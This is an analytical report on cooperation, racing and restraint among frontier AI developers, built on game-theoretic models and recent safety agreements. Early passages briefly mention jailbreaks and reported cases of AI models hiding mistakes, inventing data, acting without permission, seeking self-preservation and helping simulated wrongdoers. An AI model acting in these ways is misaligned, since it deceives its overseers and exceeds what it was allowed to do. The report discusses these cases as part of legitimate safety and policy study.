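# Stability and recovery of cooperation among AI developers under competitive pressure

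## What AI developers cooperate on, and what it means for cooperation to break

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing hardware, and each gains by releasing a stronger model before the others. They also share risks. An AI system that helps someone build a weapon, or that acts outside its operators' control, can harm people who never used it, and an accident at one company can lead to new regulation of all of them.

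For that reason rival developers sometimes agree, or say they would agree, to restraint, which means holding back development or release for the sake of safety and accepting slower progress or less revenue. The opposite is racing, which means developing as fast as possible while expecting rivals to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies can hold to a common level of investment in safety and still compete in research.

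### What developers can cooperate on

Warnings are the easiest thing for AI developers to share. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large developers support, announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share them. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A year later the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks.

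That exchange is confidential. Some developers also publish incident reports. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published six cases of models hiding mistakes, inventing data or acting without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Several jurisdictions already require such reports, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the rules do not reliably reveal incidents.

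Developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic ran its in-house tests on four OpenAI models, checking for flattery of users, help with misuse and attempts at self-preservation, among other things. Each company relaxed some safety filters for the other, and the two exchanged results before publishing. OpenAI (2025) released its half the same day. Anthropic's testers found no egregiously misaligned model from either company, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated wrongdoers more readily than they had expected. All the models were already public, so neither company had to delay a release or show the other an unfinished system.

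Common safety standards are at an earlier stage. The signatories of a White House accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Of these forms of cooperation, a coordinated pause requires developers to give up the most. In such a pause, several developers stop specified work at the same time or under the same conditions. None has been completed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people signed the call. The closest example in practice involved only one developer. Anthropic decided in late 2026 to postpone a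 large training run by at least six weeks, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

There are fewer recorded cases of cooperation where developers have more to lose by cooperating. A company loses little by telling a rival about a jailbreak, and may soon get a useful warning in return, but a company that stops training can lose its place among the leading developers.

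### Two games that are easy to confuse

Where restraint is costly, developers may face a collective action problem, in which all of them would do better if all held back, yet each expects to do better by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. Each model has two developers, A and B. The scores are invented, higher is better, and A's score comes first.

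Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Trusting B doesn't give A a reason to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A can expect 3p from holding back and 5p + (1 − p) from racing. The difference is 1 + p, so the more confident A is that B will hold back, the more A gains by racing, at least when they play only once.

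The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. The political scientist Robert Jervis used it in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why states can fail to reach goals they all share. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well. One who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the others with nothing. In the table, A does better by restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A believes B will restrain with probability p, restraint is the better choice when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p must be greater than two-thirds.

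Writers on AI disagree about which game describes an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes that case. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt, because the risks of war and of losing control of the system would make even winning dangerous.

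That argument concerns states and is weaker for companies. A government that fears a catastrophe must consider its own survival, but a company is deterred mainly by harm it would bear itself. Askell and colleagues note that much of the harm from AI is likely to fall on third parties or to exceed what any firm could pay. The same technology could therefore put two governments in a stag hunt and two companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

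There may also be no dilemma. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses, two players who both cut corners do better than two who both play safe if the risk of disaster is ignored. When that risk is included, mutual safety is better only if the maximum risk is above about 13 percent. Roussel and colleagues, who model states, likewise find that whether there is a dilemma depends on the feared severity of a disaster, the winner's advantage and the size of the leader's lead.

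The answer matters because it determines what an agreement must contain. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who is holding back, so the parties mainly need reassurance. Verification, meaning checks by rivals or third parties that a developer is keeping its agreement, can provide that reassurance even if it is imperfect. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confident each party needs to be that the other will hold back. If mutual restraint were worth 10 points in the stag hunt table instead of 4, A would need to be only 22 percent confident that B would hold back.

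In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer that is certain its rival is holding back still does better by racing. Cooperation requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the same distinction, describing agreements in coordination games as largely self-enforcing and those in the prisoner's dilemma as needing monitoring and enforcement. It adds that parties who all want an agreement may want different ones, and each can hold out for the terms it prefers.

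Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Developers usually don't know which game they are in, because none can see its rivals' payoffs, and this favours designing for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose developer A is sure that its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt but sees more than a one-in-three chance that developer B's are those of a prisoner's dilemma. A should then judge B too likely to race for restraint to be worth the risk.

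### Five factors that make restraint easier

Askell and colleagues give a general rule that covers both tables. Let a be a developer's payoff when both restrain, b its payoff when it restrains alone, c when it races alone and d when both race. Restraint is rational if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each of their five factors moves one term:

- High trust is a larger p. What a company discloses about its plans and conduct feeds directly into it. Trust also tends to reinforce itself in both directions: if one company visibly loses confidence in another, the other has reason to lose confidence in return. Frontier developers do not start from a high base, given what Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes as years of feuds.
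- Shared upside is a larger a, the gain from restraining together. It rises when customers pay more for safe products. Joint safety work can raise it too: Bowman and colleagues report that OpenAI's tests taught Anthropic about weaknesses in its own models.
- Low exposure is a higher b, a smaller loss for the company that holds back alone. The loss can be large if the first company to market locks in customers and takes the scarce chips and researchers. Plans for record stock-market listings, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list among the pressures on Anthropic and OpenAI, probably make it larger. On the other side, latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and Askell and colleagues concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist.
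- Low advantage is a smaller c, the prize for racing while others wait. Fines and legal liability shrink it. A close contest enlarges it, because a short sprint is then enough to change who leads.
- Shared downside is a lower d. The worse a general race looks to the companies themselves, the more they will give up to avoid one. Here, too, harm to outsiders counts only so far as law, customers or conscience make the company feel it.

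The list has an older pedigree. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* names the same five conditions for cooperation between states.

Trust, one of the five, needs a qualification. Askell and colleagues say that more trust strengthens the incentive to cooperate except in games where each side wants to do the opposite of the other. The prisoner's dilemma above is another exception, because a higher p favours racing. Their adjustment for games played in sequence removes this exception by treating trust as the belief that the rival will hold back if the developer does, and race if the developer races. A developer fully confident of that compares 3 points for mutual restraint with 1 for mutual racing, and holds back.

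A change in payoffs can also turn one game into the other. If a lone racer in the prisoner's dilemma is fined 2.5 points, racing against a rival who restrains yields 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for restraint. The game is then a stag hunt, and restraint is the better choice above the same two-thirds threshold. If every racer is fined, even when both race, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A commitment mechanism works in this way, by penalizing a broken promise or making the promise impossible to break.

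### Four ways cooperation ends

Real cooperation comes in degrees, which the two-way choice in the tables leaves out, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A company may also fall short without meaning to, or sign terms too vague for anyone to tell whether it has kept them. It helps to separate four things that people tend to lump together as the collapse of an agreement.

A breach is an act that breaks an agreement or a stated commitment. For example, a Forum member would commit a breach if it agreed to share a type of vulnerability and then withheld one. Rivals can respond to an act as a breach only if the terms were clear and they find out about it. The detection lag is the time between a change in a developer's conduct and its rivals learning of it. During that time, the company in breach gets the lone racer's payoff.

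A trust shock sharply lowers one developer's belief that another will cooperate. It can happen without a breach, and a rumour of a secret training run could be enough. In the stag hunt, if A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back drops from 80 to 60 percent, it falls below the two-thirds threshold and A should race, even though no payoff has changed and B has done nothing wrong. B will then see A racing and race too.

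Gradual erosion has no such moment. One company cuts a week from its safety testing to get ahead, its competitor cuts a little more, and each cut is too small to count as a violation. Payoffs can also change gradually. If growing markets raise the lone racer's payoff in the stag hunt from 3 to 4.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though no one has broken an agreement.

Finally, a developer outside the agreement can catch up with those inside it. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer. Suppose one developer racing is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for the rest, and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. With three rivals, the chance that all hold back is 73 percent, above the stag hunt's threshold.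 A fourth rival lowers it to 66 percent, just below the threshold, so the members may have reason to race even if they trust one another as much as before.

The right remedy depends on why cooperation broke down. Punishment may deter developers from breaching an agreement, but if the cause was a false rumour, punishment would confirm the fear that led to the breakdown. Members also cannot expel a company that never joined the agreement.

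### Lasting and coming back

Cooperation is stable if developers who are all restraining themselves continue to do so when something disturbs them. It recovers if they return to mutual restraint after it has broken down. An arrangement can have one property without the other. For example, two companies that exchange warnings might stop every few months but resume within days, because neither loses much by trying again. A pause might hold for years but be impossible to restart once it ends.

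The stag hunt shows how the second case can arise. When both developers restrain themselves, neither gains by starting to race, so restraint is stable. Racing is also stable once both are doing it, because a developer that stopped alone would get 0 points instead of 2. Which outcome they reach depends on their history as well as their present incentives, a property called path dependence.

A stronger form is hysteresis, in which restoring a state takes better conditions than maintaining it would have. Suppose the lone racer's payoff rises to 4.5, so both developers start to race, and then falls back to 3. Restraint used to hold under these incentives, but each developer now sees the other racing and has little reason to think it two-thirds likely to stop. Getting one of them to stop first would require raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to above 2, which was unnecessary while the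 agreement held.

Cooperation may also be hard to restore if trust returns more slowly than it is lost. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of simulated settings for training AI agents, includes a recovery task. Two agents start just after a crisis and have 150 steps to rebuild trust to 90 percent of its maximum, under a rule that weights bad conduct three times as heavily as good. A single lapse therefore undoes several steps of progress. The designers chose the three-to-one ratio, so the simulation is not evidence that companies forgive at that rate.

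## Mathematical models of when rivals hold back without being forced

Researchers who model AI races derive payoffs like those in the tables above from assumptions about how fast developers work, what they earn and how dangerous the technology is. They can then ask when self-interested rivals would hold back without a regulator or binding contract. To answer this, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

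### Teams that choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presented the first formal model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

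If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and it falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, which is what a high µ means. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

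| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether the race is close. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

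In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, and then the race ends. They suggest that teams might reach the same result gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others, but they concede in a footnote that the model doesn't include this process. Because teams cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach, the model cannot show how cooperation breaks down or recovers.

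### Two firms that can answer each other

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model the missing responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Each of two firms can raise its capability at any speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a steady rate g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, can grow with the distance above the threshold.

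Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of

exp(αA − βB).

Here α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Because the function is exponential, each further step in capability multiplies profit by the same factor. Firms discount future profit at rate r.

The firms move at speed 1 when both race and at speed g when both pace, so that under pacing capability advances no faster than the ability to make it safe. Profit grows at the rate α − β in a race and at g(α − β) under pacing. Pacing therefore reduces the growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β) and removes the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than that reduction, both firms do better by racing.

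A leader that slows down while its rival continues to race has to clear a higher bar. It gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth, and the rival's progress eats into its profit just as before. Slowing without the rival's cooperation pays only if the hazard exceeds that larger cost. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
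| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle region exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If rivals' products did not compete, a leader would slow down on its own at the same level of danger where both would want to slow down together.

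Roussel and colleagues find a similar pair of thresholds for states. At one level of feared loss, a state pauses if its rival does too, and at another it pauses even if its rival keeps racing. The leader and the laggard have different thresholds in their model, so a leader that expects to win may pause while the laggard races.

In the racing-only region, two firms prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust or monitoring would change that preference. Fudenberg and Koh also show that if firms discount the future heavily enough, even strategies that depend on the whole history of conduct cannot sustain pacing in this region.

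### A worked example

This example of the middle region uses Fudenberg and Koh's model, with round numbers and arithmetic supplied by this report. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.75 at any distance above the threshold. The hazard then lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are possible.

Suppose both firms start level on the threshold. For each unit of current profit,

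- pacing for ever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400;
- racing for ever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.75) = 1/2.75 = 0.364.

If each firm had to choose a speed at the start and stick to it, their payoffs would be as follows, with A's first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.267, 0.444 |
| A races | 0.444, 0.267 | 0.364, 0.364 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms in the model see each other's capability and can change speed at any time. If A speeds up, B does too, and A ends up with 0.364 instead of the 0.444 it would get if B didn't respond. A had 0.400 before speeding up, so it has no reason to start. Quick responses turn the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, in which either pacing or racing can last.

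It also explains why one firm cannot leave a race on its own. If firms A and B are level and A slows down, B still sets the frontier, so A loses profit without reducing the danger.

A firm with a lead can do a little more, because it alone is at the frontier until its rival catches up. Suppose A is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and slows to the pacing speed, so that B catches up after 0.2 time units. If the race then resumes, A's slowdown is worth 0.350, less than the 0.364 from racing throughout. If B instead starts pacing when it draws level, the slowdown is worth 0.370. Whether A should slow down therefore depends on what it expects B to do after catching up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, where the hazard rises with distance, a leader that slows against a rival that keeps racing also does slightly worse than if it had raced, at 0.3396 against 0.3448.

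Large leads make this harder. With these numbers, a leader at the threshold does not increase its profit while it slows down to wait for its rival, and a larger lead means a longer wait. The leader will therefore slow down for a cooperative rival only if its lead is less than about 0.13.

### Two routes after a deviation

Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways for the firms to respond when one of them departs from pacing. The first is the harshest form of trigger strategy, in which both firms race forever after any departure. The second depends only on the firms' current positions. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile. Once they are level, both hold still until the threshold reaches them and then pace again.

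Permanent punishment and a forgiving rule can both sustain pacing at the same levels of risk, as long as each firm sees the other's moves at once and the hazard stays within the middle region. Permanent punishment therefore deters no better than the forgiving rule, and it rules out recovery.

Forgiveness has a limit, however, because a race takes the firms away from the threshold. Suppose they are level at a distance D above it. If they stop, the threshold needs D/g time units to reach them. During that time their profits do not grow and disaster can still strike. Waiting and then pacing is worth

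1/(r + 0.75) + [0.4 − 1/(r + 0.75)] × exp(−(r + 0.75)D/g),

which comes to 0.267 + 0.133 × exp(−7.5D). Racing on is worth 0.364 at any distance, because the hazard in this example is constant. At D = 0.03, waiting is worth 0.373 and the firms return to pacing. At D = 0.05 it is worth only 0.358 and they race for ever. The two values are equal at D = ln(11/8)/7.5, or about 0.042.

Two firms racing together move away from the threshold at a speed of 1 − g = 0.5, so they pass this point after about 0.085 time units. Both then keep racing, even if each is certain that the other would stop, because each would now lose too much by stopping. This path dependence differs from that in the stag hunt, which comes from mistrust.

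Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the hazard rises with distance, a leader above the threshold will in some cases keep racing for a while, then pause and let its rival catch up.

### When a rival finds out late

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, a developer can train a model and use it internally for months before rivals learn how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag L, so a model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only L time units after the firm develops it.

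A firm that starts racing in secret gains in two ways. Its rival continues to pace for L time units, and when the rival does respond, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close if both then race. In the example above, cheating is worth

0.444 − 0.081 × exp(−2.25L).

With no lag, this is 0.364, the value of an ordinary race. It rises with L and reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.27. At longer lags, the threat of a future race no longer deters cheating. The model's time unit has no fixed length in months, but 0.27 units is roughly how long a firm at full speed would take to raise its profit by 70 percent if its rival stood still.

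The same arithmetic for other hazards in the middle region shows how sensitive these limits are:

| Hazard | Value of racing (pacing = 0.400) | Distance beyond which level firms do not return | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.019 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.042 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.062 | 0.61 |

Cooperation is more stable when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that breaks it is hurt more by the race that follows. When the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length. But with a lag, racing is still a possible outcome at every level of danger, so greater risk alone does not get two racing firms to stop.

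An agreement can also be stable without being recoverable. Suppose both firms are pacing, A races in secret for a while, and B then finds out. A now has a lead and is above the threshold. Under the forgiving rule, A should stop and let B catch up. With a hazard of 0.75, this is worthwhile for A only if its secret race lasted less than about 0.06 time units. The threat of a race deters cheating for detection lags up to 0.27. For any lag between those figures, neither firm would choose to cheat, but an accidental breach that went undetected for the whole lag would end pacing for good. This estimate is rough because it combines the versions of the model with and without a lag.

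Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms move repeatedly, such information makes restraint possible, because each firm can respond to what its rivals do and the rivals know that it will. AI companies release new models several times a year, so the repeated case is closer to their situation, at least until one of them believes that a single breakthrough would decide the race.

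Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag. The time available to respond may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models rival countries and finds that growing computing power lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner. Delay causes a different problem in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops developing can never restart.

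### Three labs and a commercial prize

A second model compares racing and restraint in calendar time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower takeoff is usually safer. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

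When the companies race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. When a common rule sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximize their joint profits, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

The difference comes from how much safety each additional month of delay must buy. The common rule accepts another month if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month only if the reduction is about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. That figure has three parts:

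- 0.0025 is the ordinary cost of receiving profits a month later.
- 0.005 arises because a company counts only the danger to its own profits and ignores the danger to its rivals'.
- 0.075 is the contest for a commercial prize, since a company that delays alone becomes less likely to win it.

Gan takes the inputs of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. With that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from Gan's assumption, because the other two terms are too small to explain such fast racing.

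In the model, a common rule slows takeoff drastically. The share of computing power spent on research falls to 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause. Progress continues only because total computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, which adds up to more than eleven doublings in 69 months. Investors might not pay for that growth if AI models barely improved. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

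The results also depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains an average of 44 percent of the gap, compared with 65 percent in the main case. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if the neglect of rivals' losses is still present, and 20 percent if that neglect is already gone. The direction of the result stays the same under these changes, but the exact number of months deserves little weight.

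In this model, the race gets faster as the number of companies grows. With two companies, takeoff lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, companies put all the computing power they can into research, takeoff lasts under 15 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. These figures assume that adding a company does not itself increase the danger at a given research share. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

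Open source has the opposite effect. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance everyone's technology, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain, as the common rule does. The companies would slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

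If only one of the three companies adopts the coordinated research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. But the companies in this model choose one research share and keep it, so, like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, they cannot respond to a breach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a response sustains pacing.

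### Assumptions that could change the answer

All these models have few competitors. Where researchers have varied the number, more competitors usually make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it leaves out a third that could race while the others hold back, or that might mistake a justified response for a new breach.

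Researchers disagree about whether one firm's restraint spreads. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to more caution. Gan finds that the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly at that boundary, so a small slowdown does not change rivals' speed, but a large one still slows them.

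The models also assume that everyone knows and agrees on the risk. In the worked example above, a firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would value racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400. It would race even if its rival put the hazard at 0.9, and the rival would then do better to race as well. Disagreement this large is realistic. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, far below the scenario's 75 percent. At those estimates, the companies in Gan's model would put more than half their computing power into research even if there were no prize to win.

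Greater danger may not discourage racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each competitor expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so the loss gives it no reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger does discourage racing, because a firm's restraint can lead its rival to hold back too, which removes the danger. The effect of danger therefore depends largely on whether a developer believes that its own conduct affects the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that in a large enough market, firms race even when they expect the technology to have negative value for them, because a catastrophe would reach them even if they stayed out.

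Firms in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's care only about profit, so a disaster costs them only their future earnings. Owners who also cared about the people a disaster would harm would have more reason to hold back than the firms in these models do. Other motives work against restraint. For example, a company may believe that the technology is safe only in its own hands. This belief is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which always increases the risk of disaster in their model.

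The most important assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be that safety progress raises the threshold at the same rate whether the firms race or stop. If safety research sped up from g = 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the hazard of 0.75 would be well inside the pacing-only region. But some safety research may need the newest models, so pacing could slow it. If g fell to 0.2, the lower cutoff would rise to 0.8, above the hazard, and the firms would prefer to race.

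The companies could spend more on safety, but competition offsets part of the gain. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4 percent. If delay produced no new safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the companies' exposure to dangerous systems, so they would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

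## Punishment, forgiveness and the way back in repeated games

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round, and each can base its next move on what the others have done. The theory of such games is older and simpler than the models of AI races above, and it deals more directly with what should follow a breach. The examples here use the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. If both developers hold back, each gets 3 points a round. If both race, each gets 1, and if only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

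### How much the future counts

The threat of punishment deters a developer only if the developer cares about the later rounds in which it would be punished. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point two rounds away is worth δ², and so on.

The value of δ depends on impatience, since most companies prefer profit now to the same profit later, and on the chance w that there will be another round. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) note in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that a game with a constant w lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is ten rounds if w is 0.9 and two if it is 0.5.

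In an AI race, w is the chance that nobody wins outright and no disaster strikes before the next round. Suppose that a round is one generation of models and that a developer values a guaranteed point in the next round at 0.95 points now. If it sees a 10 percent chance that the current generation will end the race, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If it sees a 50 percent chance, its δ is about 0.48, which is too low for any punishment in this game to deter it. The developer is as patient as before but expects fewer rounds in which anyone could punish it, so every threat is weaker when the race seems close to its finish.

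Cooperation is even harder to sustain when everyone can foresee the final round. Neither developer can be punished after that round, so both race in it. Because both expect this, the threat of punishment also fails in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) starts from this result, that defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed. Cooperation among AI developers therefore depends partly on their not knowing when the race will end.

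### How long a punishment must last

Suppose both developers restrain until one races. Both then race for k rounds as punishment before returning to restraint. Neither can gain by ending the punishment early on its own, because restraining while the other races yields 0 instead of 1.

The breach earns the offender 2 extra points at once (5 instead of 3). Each round of punishment costs it 2 points (1 instead of 3). Restraint is therefore the better choice if

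2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ),

which means that the sum in brackets must be at least 1. For a punishment that never ends, the sum is δ/(1 − δ).

| Length of punishment | Lowest δ that deters a breach |
|---|---|
| One round | None below 1 |
| Two rounds | 0.62 |
| Three rounds | 0.54 |
| Five rounds | 0.51 |
| For ever | 0.50 |

One round of punishment is never enough, because the offender gains 2 points now and loses 2 later, when points count for less. Longer punishments deter developers who are less patient, but most of the benefit comes from the first few rounds. Going from two rounds to three lowers the required δ by about 0.07, and going from three rounds to permanent punishment lowers it by only about 0.04 more.

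A long punishment leaves developers worse off if a breach happens anyway. At δ = 0.9, unbroken restraint is worth 30 points to each developer, a three-round punishment followed by restraint is worth 24.6, and permanent racing is worth 10. A permanent punishment rules out recovery and adds almost no deterrence, unless developers are so impatient that only a very long punishment would deter them.

These thresholds show when restraint can last, but patience alone does not bring it about. Racing can last too, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, and here it can do so at any δ.

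### When someone makes a mistake

If the punishment is long enough, no one breaches the agreement on purpose. But an engineer may start a training run without knowing that the agreement covers it, and how a rule handles such accidents matters as much as how well it deters deliberate breaches.

Tit for tat is the best-known rule for repeated games. A player shows restraint in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose A and B both follow this rule and A races once by accident. In the next round, B copies that move and races, while A copies B's earlier restraint. They then keep taking turns racing, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A further error can restore mutual restraint or lead to mutual racing. Boerlijst and colleagues show that if errors continue, the four possible outcomes become equally common over a long game, however rare the errors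 are. The average then falls to 2.25 points.

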